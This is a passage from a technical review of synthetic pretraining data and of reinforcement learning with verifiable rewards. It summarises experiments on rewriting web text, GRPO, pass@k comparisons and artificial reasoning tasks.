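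An average score can also hide the damage. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) applies a method from educational testing to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on accumulated synthetic data. On school mathematics problems, skills that were already strong tended to improve, while weak ones deteriorated.

### Rewriting web pages

Developers now mostly have models rewrite human text rather than write new text from scratch. *WRAP++* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Nemotron-CC collection includes about two trillion synthetic tokens made from web pages, and that 40% of the pretraining data for Microsoft's Phi-4 was synthetic.

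A developer gives a fairly small language model a web page and an instruction, for example to turn the page into questions and answers or to explain its content as a teacher would. The developer then mixes the results with ordinary web text and pretrains a new model on the mixture.

*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) describes BeyondWeb, a version that uses many styles of rewriting. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in the result. The training mixture was 40% rewrites and 60% RedPajama, a collection of very lightly filtered web text, and the baseline was RedPajama alone. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens, the mixture raised average accuracy on 14 standard tests from 56.6% to 63.7%. The model trained on the mixture matched the baseline's final score after 23 billion tokens. Models with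 1 billion and 3 billion parameters gained about as much.

Part of this gain comes from selection, because DatologyAI rewrote pages that it had already picked for quality. A smaller experiment separates the effect of rewriting from that of selection. DatologyAI trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. A model trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens of selected web text scored 45.5%. Replacing the second pass with rewrites of the same pages raised the score to 49.2%, which was also higher than the 46.2% scored by a model trained on 20 billion tokens of distinct web text.

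Still, the rewriter was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on far more than 10 billion tokens, so it could have added some knowledge from its own training to the rewrites.

### Writing new documents without a teacher

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, ruled out this source of help. Every model in their main procedure learned from the same fixed collection of web text:

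1. A search program finds pairs of documents about similar things, such as a research paper and computer code that implements it.
2. A model that has already pretrained on the collection learns to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. This model receives documents drawn at random from the collection and writes a new, related one for each.
4. A new model pretrains from scratch on the human and synthetic documents together.

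They tested this with models of 3 billion parameters. In the smaller experiment, they had 10 billion tokens of human text and enough compute to train on 200 billion. The baseline was trained on 20 passes through the human text and answered 47.7% of questions correctly, averaged over six tests. With 75 billion synthetic tokens in the mixture and the same compute, the score was 50.0%. A model trained on 200 billion distinct human tokens scored 53.2%, so the synthetic text provided 42% of the gain from having 20 times as much human text.

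A larger experiment used 50 billion human tokens and enough compute to train on a trillion. The synthetic text provided 48% of the corresponding gain in accuracy, but the gain itself was only 0.84 percentage points. On one set of held-out web text, the synthetic text provided only about a sixth of the improvement in perplexity.

No checker screened these documents for training. An automated fact-checker found errors in 15.1% of them in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. In one real forum post about San Diego coffee houses, the poster called Caffe Calabria by far the best and complained about the baristas at Café Lestat. A synthetic document based on that post named Café Lestat the clear winner and praised its baristas.

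The text still improved the model, which is evidence against the claim that computing power can be turned into useful training data only where a checker exists.

It may seem odd that a model's output could help when plain samples from a model teach it nothing new. The difference lies in the second step. Ordinary pretraining treats documents as separate, so the model never has to learn what two documents have in common. Yang and colleagues suppose that related documents share an underlying concept c. Predicting document d₂ from document d₁ then means

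P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ P(d₂ | c) · P(c | d₁)

where the sum runs over all possible concepts. The model has to infer the concept from the first document and then write something else about it. The links between documents were in the human collection all along, and the synthetic text puts what the model learned from them into a form that ordinary pretraining can use. This is their interpretation, and they don't prove that real models work this way.

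### Getting more out of a small collection

In two projects from 2026, researchers started with very little human text and measured how much rewriting it helped. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained models of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. They trained their baseline on the text repeatedly, with strong measures against memorisation, and it reached a loss of 3.55 on new text from the same source. Then they used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite every document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. Training with 32 rewrites per document lowered the loss to 3.41. They estimate that the baseline would have needed 1.48 times as much human text to match this.

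The rewrites averaged 708 tokens each and totaled about 3.7 billion tokens, but they helped only as much as roughly 100 million tokens of fresh text would have. The gains had also nearly stopped by that point.

Kim and colleagues got further by joining related pieces into long documents, which they call megadocs. They tried two ways of making them:

- **Stitching** puts all the rewrites of a page one after another, followed by the original. This raised the estimated data efficiency from 1.48 to 1.64.
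- **Inserting reasoning** keeps the original page but splits it at many points. At each one, the Llama model adds an explanation of how the text so far leads to what comes next. This raised the figure to 1.80.

The advantage over separate rewrites grew with the number of rewrites. It was largest on long texts such as computer science papers, though short documents benefited too. The inserted reasoning also gives the Llama model the most opportunity to pass on its own knowledge.

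SynPro, Yu and Xiong's method, also trains the rewriter. This model, which has 1 billion parameters, either rephrases a document or reformats it, for instance as a question with its answer. Reinforcement learning rewards rewrites for good writing, faithfulness to the source document, and influence, an estimate of how much a rewrite would help the model that is currently pretraining. Yu and Xiong estimate influence by comparing that model's loss on the rewrite before and after the model trains on a separate set of reference tasks. If the loss falls a lot, the model probably learns similar things from the rewrite and the tasks.

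When pretraining stops improving the model, they update the rewriter, add its new output to the old, and continue. Three rounds were enough. They gave each model a tenth of the text that would make the best use of its size, and measured average accuracy on nine tests:

| Model size | Human text available | Repeating that text | With SynPro | Distinct human text throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion tokens | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
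| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion tokens | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 2 billion | 4 billion tokens | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

The last column shows models that trained on as many tokens as the SynPro models but had no shortage of human text. Yu and Xiong calculate that SynPro was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much distinct text as repetition was.

The two larger models beat those trained on unlimited human text, but not on every test. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage, the models trained on distinct human text scored higher at all three sizes. SynPro's lead came from tests such as CommonsenseQA and the harder of two sets of science questions. Much of its synthetic text is written as questions and answers, so part of the gain probably comes from practice with that format.

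With a trained rewriter, SynPro closed 79% of the gap between repetition and distinct human text at 400 million parameters, compared with 39% when an untrained rewriter did the same two kinds of rewriting. Training raised the share of reformatted texts that were faithful to their sources from about a third to 96%. Discarding older rewrites in each round also made results worse, which fits what Gerstgrasser and colleagues found about keeping old data.

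In SynPro, another model checks each reformatted text against its source. This is much easier than judging whether a text is true, and it works for any subject, but it doesn't catch mistakes in the source.

### Why rewriting helps

A rewrite adds no facts beyond those in the page and the rewriter's own training text, but it can add the results of computation, as records of Stockfish's chess games do. For example, the rewriter has already picked out the main point or worked out which question a paragraph answers.

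DatologyAI's experiments suggest which changes matter. Plain summaries, which pack the same content into fewer words, raised the score from 45.5% to 46.7%, about a third of the gain from full rewriting. Format accounts for a little more of the gain. Less than 4% of web text is conversational, while the tests consist of questions, and most users ask questions too. When DatologyAI raised the share of natural conversations to half, without any rewriting, accuracy on tests with worked examples rose from 43.2% to 44.1%.

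Variety in the rewrites also matters. In long training runs, the benefit of a single style of rewriting levelled off, while BeyondWeb's mixture of styles kept helping. Kim and colleagues found that with more rewrites, the model could be trained on the original text more times before the repetition did harm.

Stitching worked best with the original page at the end, which meant the model had to predict a detailed page from less detailed versions of it. Kim and colleagues suspect that this harder direction has more structure to learn, in the sense of epiplexity.

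The rewriter's knowledge seems to matter less than one might expect. DatologyAI compared four rewriters, and the one with the lowest test scores produced the best training data. Increasing the rewriter's size from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters helped, but going from 3 billion to 8 billion added only 0.4 points. If rewriting helped mainly by transferring the rewriter's knowledge, stronger models should have produced clearly better data.

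### How much synthetic text is too much

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compares mixtures of unfiltered web text, rewrites of that text, and "textbooks" that a model wrote from scratch on topics taken from the web. The researchers trained more than a thousand models, with up to 3 billion parameters each, on these mixtures.

- **Rewrites.** A mixture with one third rewrites reached the same loss as web text alone five to ten times faster, given a large amount of training data. Rewrites alone were no faster than web text. The best share settled at around 30%.
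- **Textbooks.** A third of textbooks beat pure web text once training passed about 20 billion tokens, but two thirds did worse than pure web text. Textbooks alone were worse still.

Models trained once on textbook mixtures showed some of the patterns that model collapse theory predicts, but models trained on rewrites did not. This is likely because a rewrite takes its subject matter from a page written by a person, while a textbook written from scratch contains only what the model that wrote it tends to produce. The large speed-up is also partly due to the poor quality of unfiltered web text.

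The best share of synthetic text depends on how much human text is available. Kang and colleagues had plenty of human text, and in their experiments larger models tolerated a high synthetic share less well. Yang and colleagues had little, and 37.5% of the tokens in their smaller experiment were synthetic.

It is less clear whether rewriting will still help at the size of the largest models. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, estimated how much a rewritten token is worth compared with a fresh one. They extended the usual scaling law for a model with N parameters and D tokens of human text by adding D′ rewritten tokens:

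loss = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η·D′)^β

The other letters are constants, and η is the value of a rewritten token. It falls as the rewrites pile up:

η = (R/r) · (1 − e^(−r/R)), where r = D′/D

The first rewrites are worth almost as much as fresh text. But even unlimited rewriting is worth only R times the human text. The ceiling R gets lower for larger models and for models with more human text per parameter. The constants that Qin and colleagues fitted give these ceilings at 20 tokens of human text per parameter, which is roughly the amount that makes the best use of compute:

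| Model size | Most that rewriting can add | Most that repetition can add |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | about 35 times the human text | about 14 times |
| 100 million | about 7 times | about 8 times |
| 600 million | about 0.7 times | about 4 times |
| 7 billion | about 0.03 times | about 1.5 times |

By this estimate, rewriting would be almost useless for a model with 7 billion parameters. That row is an extrapolation, since the largest models tested had 600 million.

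DatologyAI nevertheless measured a large gain at 8 billion parameters, with a similar amount of text per parameter. The two results conflict less than they seem to because they rest on different measurements. Qin and colleagues measured how well a model predicts more text from the collection it trained on, so making the text cleaner or more like a test brings little benefit on that measure. DatologyAI started from lightly filtered web text and measured accuracy on questions. Rewriting may therefore keep improving the quality of training text at model sizes where it no longer substitutes for more text. Kim and colleagues also found, contrary to the table, that synthetic data helped more capable models more. Nobody has published a comparable test at the size of the largest models.

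### Subjects without source text

Rewriting needs source pages instead of a checker, so it works for history and cookery as well as for mathematics. It can also help with narrow subjects. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, proposes turning a small specialised collection into many varied texts so that an existing model can learn its contents. But a developer still needs the collection, so rewriting cannot fill gaps in what the source texts cover.

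Combining pages can help a little more than rewriting them one at a time. *WRAP++* follows the links between web pages and has a model write questions that need facts from two of them. The resulting text can include a connection that neither page mentions. Pairing pages at random brought little improvement over using single pages, because the model made up connections between unrelated texts.

Rewriting can worsen coverage of things that are already rare. Yu and Xiong's base model produced text that was more predictable than the human originals, and training it for faithfulness removed most but not all of this difference. *Position* warns that automatic filters can also mistake uncommon but genuine language for poor text and remove it. If a dialect has few pages online, the filter could remove some of them and the rewriter could turn the rest into standard English.

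## Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes solutions to problems with known answers, a program compares each result with the correct one, and training makes the solutions that pass more probable. Because the program identifies which attempts succeeded, the model can use computing power to produce new training material without the source pages that rewriting needs. People supply the problems and answers, but the collections can be small. One experiment described below used 2,000 problems, and another used 48,000.

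RLVR clearly makes models better at solving problems on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve problems that its starting model would almost never solve, even with many attempts.

### Learning from a group of answers

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, or a close relative. A round of training goes like this:

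1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16 of them. Each may run to thousands of tokens, since the model writes out its reasoning before it gives a result.
2. The checker's verdict becomes the answer's reward r, either 1 or 0. For mathematics, the checker usually compares only the final result with the known one and ignores the reasoning.
3. The training program computes each answer's advantage, A = (r − m) / d, where m is the mean reward in the group and d is the standard deviation of the rewards.
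4. The program adjusts the model's parameters. Every token in an answer with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and every token in an answer with a negative advantage becomes less probable, in proportion to A.
5. To keep the change small, the program divides each token's new probability by the probability it had when the model wrote the answer. Once this ratio has moved past 1 + ε or 1 − ε in the intended direction, the token has no further effect.

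Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If only 1 of the 16 is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one.

If all 16 answers fail, or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean. Every advantage is then zero, and the question produces no gradient, however much computing power went into the attempts. A model therefore learns nothing from attempting problems far beyond its ability. Self-play in Go avoids this because every game has a winner.

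### How little a rare success teaches

Even when some answers pass, the checker's verdicts contain little information. If each answer has a chance s of passing, one verdict provides at most

H(s) = −s · log₂ s − (1 − s) · log₂(1 − s)

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at a success rate of 50%. When nearly every attempt fails, one more failure is no surprise and teaches almost nothing.

| Chance that one answer passes | Most that one verdict can teach | Groups of 16 with both passes and failures |
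|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 81% |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 1.6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 bits | 0.0016% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, a thousand answers provide about 11 bits in total. If each answer is 5,000 tokens long, the model must generate five million tokens to get those 11 bits. In pretraining, by contrast, the model gets a correction at every token.

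Problems that are too easy also waste computing power. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RLVR directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters, without any worked examples. About two thirds of their mathematics problems took at most 4,000 tokens to solve correctly, and too much training on these stalled the model's progress. They conclude that the problems have to get harder as the model improves.

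### The ideal update only reweights the starting model

Many versions of RLVR add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Wu and colleagues derive the exact form of the best possible outcome of training with this penalty.

For a question x, let q(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, and let R(x,y) be the reward. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

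average reward under π − (1/β) · KL(π‖q)

KL(π‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/q(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. A large β means a weak penalty. Now define a new policy

π*(y|x) = q(y|x) · exp(βR(x,y)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for R gives

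R = (1/β) · (log π* − log q + log Z)

When this replaces R in the quantity to maximise, the terms with q cancel, which leaves

(1/β) · (log Z − KL(π‖π*))

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Since R is either 0 or 1, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, e^β/Z, and that of every wrong answer by 1/Z. If c is the starting model's total probability of answering correctly, the new total is

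e^β · c / (1 − c + e^β · c)

With β = 5, a success rate of 1% becomes 60%. If one correct solution was nine times as likely as another before training, it is still nine times as likely afterward. An answer with zero probability stays at zero.

This still allows RLVR to go beyond its starting model, because almost no answer has a probability of exactly zero and e^β can be enormous. Tang and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.0001, which corresponds to a β of roughly 10,000, and e^10,000 has more than 4,000 digits. Such a factor could in principle turn a solution with a starting chance of one in a trillion into a near certainty, but in practice training cannot reinforce a correct answer that the model never produces.

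The formula also implies that training never lowers the chance of a correct answer to any question, so pass@k cannot fall for any k. If a real model loses the ability to solve some questions, the cause must be something the formula leaves out. One possible cause is that a real model uses the same parameters for all questions, while the formula treats each question separately.

### Behind the starting model after hundreds of attempts

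*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) compared real models before and after RLVR and showed that they do lose questions. The starting models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The tests were six collections of mathematics problems, from school word problems (GSM8K) to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult American competition.

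For each problem they drew n answers, between 128 and 1,024 depending on the test, and counted the correct ones, c. They then estimated pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With one correct answer among 128, for example, pass@64 is one half.

With a single attempt, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts, k, grew, the starting models caught up, usually when k was in the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On Minerva, a collection of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Two trained models known for their results on AIME 2024 led by nearly 30 points at the start but also eventually fell behind. The pattern was the same for programming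 problems and problems with pictures.

In a training run on 2,000 competition problems, the share of separate test problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 10.2% to 28.3% over 450 steps, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once before reinforcement learning and 19 afterward, all of them among the original 23.

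A model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read through the solutions to the hardest problems by hand, those that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the starting model had solved 25 such problems, with at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trained model had also solved 25, with at least one sound solution for 23. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found sound solutions to 5 of 6 problems for the starting model and 4 of 6 for the trained one. The starting models could therefore solve most of these problems with sound reasoning, though the check covered only a few dozen problems.

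One of their tests gave the opposite result. On MATH500, a set of easier competition problems, all six versions of reinforcement learning they tried raised the starting model's score at k = 256 by 0.2 to 1.2 points. But the starting model already solved 96.2% of these problems, which left little to gain, and longer training with GRPO lowered the score below the starting model's.

Distillation had a different effect. DeepSeek had trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions written by the much larger R1, and this model stayed well above its starting model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while current forms of RLVR only make existing ones more frequent. Tang and colleagues saw a similar advantage for distillation when they tried both methods on a 104-billion-parameter model. Long RLVR training brought it to 71% on AIME 2024,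 and training on solutions from their trillion-parameter model brought it to 86%.

In both cases, however, the teacher had been trained with reinforcement learning. Distillation moves ability from one model to another, so it cannot explain how the strongest model got its ability.

### Questions gained and lost

An overall score can hide changes in which questions a model solves, so Wu and colleagues compared models question by question, sampling 4,096 or 8,192 answers per question in mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 in most other subjects. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model ever solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did.

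Their main test case was ProRL, a project at the chip maker Nvidia that trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual. To keep the model exploring, ProRL periodically replaced the reference model in the penalty with a newer version. In the derivation above, each replacement starts a new round of reweighting from a better q, so the model can move much further from its original starting point. ProRL's developers claim that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. They argue that the narrowing Yue and colleagues found is limited to fields such as mathematics, where the starting models had already received a lot of training.

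| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, version 2 (1.5 billion) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

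Every model lost more questions than it gained. Two equally able models would also differ on some questions by chance, but their gains and losses would be about equal. The difference for ProRL is far too large to be chance, though Phi-4's 16 gains and 23 losses could easily be. Four of ProRL's eight authors also worked on this comparison, so it isn't the work of a rival group.

The ratio of losses to gains still makes ProRL look worse than it is, because there were more questions to lose than to gain. The starting model had solved 2,563 questions and failed on 841. ProRL's second version failed on 6.8% of the questions the starting model had solved, and solved 5.7% of those it had failed on. Some of the 841 may also be impossible for any model of this size, since the tests include questions about obscure facts.

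The counts also leave out the logic puzzles on which ProRL did best. These come from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. ProRL had trained on such puzzles and knew the expected answer format, but its starting model often gave the right answer in a form that the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more formats, which ProRL's original evaluation had not done. The results then varied a lot from puzzle to puzzle:

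| Puzzle | Starting model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Largest number of attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| BoxNet (planning how to move boxes) | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Power functions | 47% | 62% | 1,024 | 100% | 90% |

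Given 4,096 attempts, the starting model could also solve nine in ten of the graph colouring puzzles with 20 points, although the first attempts suggest that ProRL had learned something completely new. On power functions, ProRL's score reached 90% after eight attempts and stayed there for the next thousand. Training seems to have made correct answers to the remaining power-function puzzles extremely rare.

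The losses may come from RLVR itself more than from the problems used for training. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same problems, one with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and the other by having it imitate worked solutions. On Minerva, the DAPO model got 41% right on the first attempt and the imitating model 36%. With 256 attempts per problem, the DAPO model solved 55%, the imitating model 67%, and the starting model 63%.

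### Evidence that training extends a model's reach

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, uses a stricter measure that counts an answer as a success only if both the reasoning and the result are correct. By this measure, RLVR did extend what models could solve in both mathematics and programming. The paper also gives a theoretical argument that RLVR can favour correct reasoning even when only the final result is checked. This makes sense if correct reasoning reaches the right result more often than faulty reasoning does, because it is then rewarded more often.

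If so, some of the starting models' lead at large k comes from answers that are right by accident. Such accidents seem to have been rare, judging by the solutions that Yue and colleagues read, but those solutions covered only a small number of problems.

Tang and colleagues tracked pass@1024 early in the trillion-parameter model's training. The score rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening, and suggest that each side of the dispute is right about a different stage of training.

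The early rise does not necessarily mean that the model discovered new reasoning, though. The pretrained model rarely wrote out step-by-step solutions, the reward required answers in a particular format, and the limit on answer length grew from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during this stage. The model may have begun to solve some problems just because it wrote more. Tang and colleagues call the knowledge from pretraining "a rigid upper bound" on what reinforcement learning can achieve. The levelling off fits that claim, but it could also come from this particular set of problems or this way of training.

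In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems. On most tests, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. On BoxNet, which the starting model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. This supports the view of ProRL's developers that training expands a model's reach mainly where the starting model is weak. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on one programming test, so the results also depend on the choice of training problems.

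Cheng and colleagues explain both directions with a simple theory in which a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training raises the probability of strategies that worked on the training problems, including on other questions that the model treats as similar. Questions that need one of these strategies become easier, even if the starting model hardly ever tried it there, while questions that need a different strategy become harder. Unlike the reweighting formula, the theory allows training on one question to change the answers to others, and it accounts for losses that the formula alone cannot. The proofs cover only a simplified model with a fixed list of strategies.

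### What changes in the solutions

Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' strategies. For 240 questions, they drew 16 solutions each from the starting model and the trained model, and used a language model to sort them by approach. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used an approach absent from the starting model's 16. In one programming task, the starting model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 solutions used binary search, which is faster.

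Sixteen solutions are too few to show that an approach is new. If the starting model uses an approach 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that it won't appear in any of the 16. The starting model could already use binary search, since it did so on other questions.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how many of a model's token choices have to change for it to improve. On 120 AIME problems, RLVR had raised the pass@1 of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then generated solutions with the starting model, but whenever the trained model's most likely token was different, they used that token instead. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement.

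Four per cent of a typical solution is still about 250 tokens, and each of them affects everything the starting model writes afterwards. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the starting model to begin with that word alone recovered 35% of the improvement. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking a step, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, pass@1 fell to 4.5%. The trained model seems to have learned where a particular word helps.

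The two models combined also solved more problems when given many attempts. At k = 256, they solved 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the starting model, although the lead over the starting model could be chance. The trained model's choices were therefore useful even on problems it did not solve alone. Its narrower range of solutions may be a side effect of training that a better method could avoid. Zhang and colleagues point out that these results do not show that RLVR created reasoning that was unavailable to the starting model.

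### Guesses, token limits and the choice of k

Pass@k is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, particularly at large k, because a correct answer can be a lucky guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of finding the answer to a given problem within 1,024 attempts, and would almost always find it within 8,192. Models do not guess evenly, but lucky guesses probably help starting models more than trained ones, because starting models vary their results more. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 16 attempts at a problem produced an average of 9.4 different results from the starting model and 8.0 from the trained one.

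Programming is a better test because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found that starting models overtook trained ones in programming too. On one set of 323 programming problems, the first version of ProRL lost 21 and gained 10. So guessing can explain part of the crossing in mathematics, but not the whole pattern.

Limits on the length of an answer distort the comparison in another way. A model that runs out of tokens before it gives a result scores zero, even if its reasoning was on the right track. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with their starting models, which could all already write long chains of reasoning. The study splits each change in pass@1 into three parts:

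- **Finishing** is the change from giving a result within the token limit more or less often.
- **Reliability** is the change from being right more or less often when the model does finish.
- **Reach** is the score on problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model always got wrong.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Much of the trained models' advantage disappeared when the starting models could use more tokens. On problems where the trained models had done better under the 4,000-token limit, they scored 68%, while the starting models rose from 44% to 80% when allowed 64,000 tokens. In the 16 cases where the starting model already finished nearly all its answers within the training limit, most of the gain was in reliability.

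Net reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four test sets. Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem, so Yang examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. Further attempts and a reading of the solutions left only five that the starting model could not solve.

This is strong evidence that RLVR mostly improves reliability, but the definition of reach is strict. It excludes problems on which the starting model sometimes ran out of tokens. If those count as unsolved, the net reach of ProRL's second version rises to 6.7 points, though more tokens would presumably let the starting model solve some of them.

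The required format can cause a similar confusion. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and graded its answers twice, once with the format rules and once without. Short training greatly raised the first score but changed the second much less, so the model had mostly learned to follow the format. Another 2,000 steps raised the score without format rules from 30% to 41%, which shows that the model also got better at solving problems. They also tested a mathematics model of the same size on 29 school problems that it had got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. The starting model solved each of them within 64 attempts.

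The conclusion can depend on the choice of k. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model led the starting model by 57.1% to 52.5% at k = 128, but the two were level at k = 256. A researcher who stopped at 128 would have concluded that training had extended the model's reach.

If a model needed thousands of attempts to solve a puzzle and now usually solves it on the first, that is progress for a developer who wants training data, even if pass@4096 barely changes. The next round of training can then use harder puzzles. But none of these experiments shows a model reliably solving a kind of problem that its starting model never solved in thousands of attempts. BoxNet comes closest, but ProRL's first attempt there still fails nine times in ten. A clearer test would use tasks designed so that the starting model almost always fails.

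## Experiments on tasks the starting model never solved

When a trained model solves a problem that its starting model never solved, it may have found a new procedure or be using one that the starting model knew but rarely used. It is hard to tell which for an ordinary language model, because nobody can search its pretraining text for every procedure it might have learned. Researchers have therefore built artificial tasks and controlled what the model sees before reinforcement learning, so they know which procedures it has never seen. In many of these tasks, a program can check each step of a solution as well as the final result.

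### How short tasks can lead to long ones

A model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail, which can easily happen on long tasks. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 20% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. At 90% per step, the chance is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

The model does not have to start with ten steps, though. It solves a two-step task 4% of the time, so about half of all groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success. If training on two-step tasks makes each step more reliable, and the steps stay as reliable in longer tasks, the ten-step task gradually comes within reach:

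| Success rate per step | Two-step task | Ten-step task | Groups of 16 with a success on the ten-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 0.00001% | 0.0002% |
| 40% | 16% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 36% | 0.6% | 9% |
| 80% | 64% | 11% | 84% |
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 99.9% |

Once the model gets each step right around 60% of the time, it can start to learn from the ten-step task itself. In each round, it trains only on solutions it can already find in a realistic number of attempts, so no single round goes beyond the practical support of the model that begins it. A series of rounds can go beyond the practical support of the original model because each round begins with a better model than the last.

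The calculation assumes that joining steps takes no skill beyond carrying out each of them. Experiments show that this is often wrong.

### A language with twenty letters

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) controlled everything their model learned. They invented a language of 20 letters, each standing for up to three strings of two to six letters, with no string belonging to more than one letter. An expansion replaces a letter with one of its strings, and a contraction replaces a string with its letter. They pretrained a small language model from scratch on random chains of expansions and contractions, in which every step applied exactly one rule.

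In the reinforcement learning task, a program starts with a single letter and expands it several times. The model gets the resulting word and has to contract it back to the original letter, writing out each step. For example, the program may turn a into qs, then nds, then ndiq. The model can solve this one contraction at a time:

1. Replace nd with q, which gives qiq.
2. Replace iq with s, which gives qs.
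3. Replace qs with a.

A solution can be at most 256 tokens long. At level 1, a solution that does one contraction at a time fits within this limit. At level 2 it is one contraction too long, and at level 5 it is four too long, so the model needs shortcuts that pretraining did not include. One kind, a macro contraction, combines steps that depend on each other, such as turning qiq straight into a. The other, a parallel contraction, carries out independent steps at once, such as turning ndiq into qs.

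The model trained with GRPO on problems from levels 1 to 3. A solution earned the reward if it had the right format and ended with the right letter. The checker did not test whether the steps in between obeyed the rules, so the model could also have earned the reward with replacements that the language does not allow.

Abdulsalam and colleagues gave the starting model up to 1,024 attempts at each of 16 new problems per level:

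| Level | Contractions over the limit | Solved within 64 attempts | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
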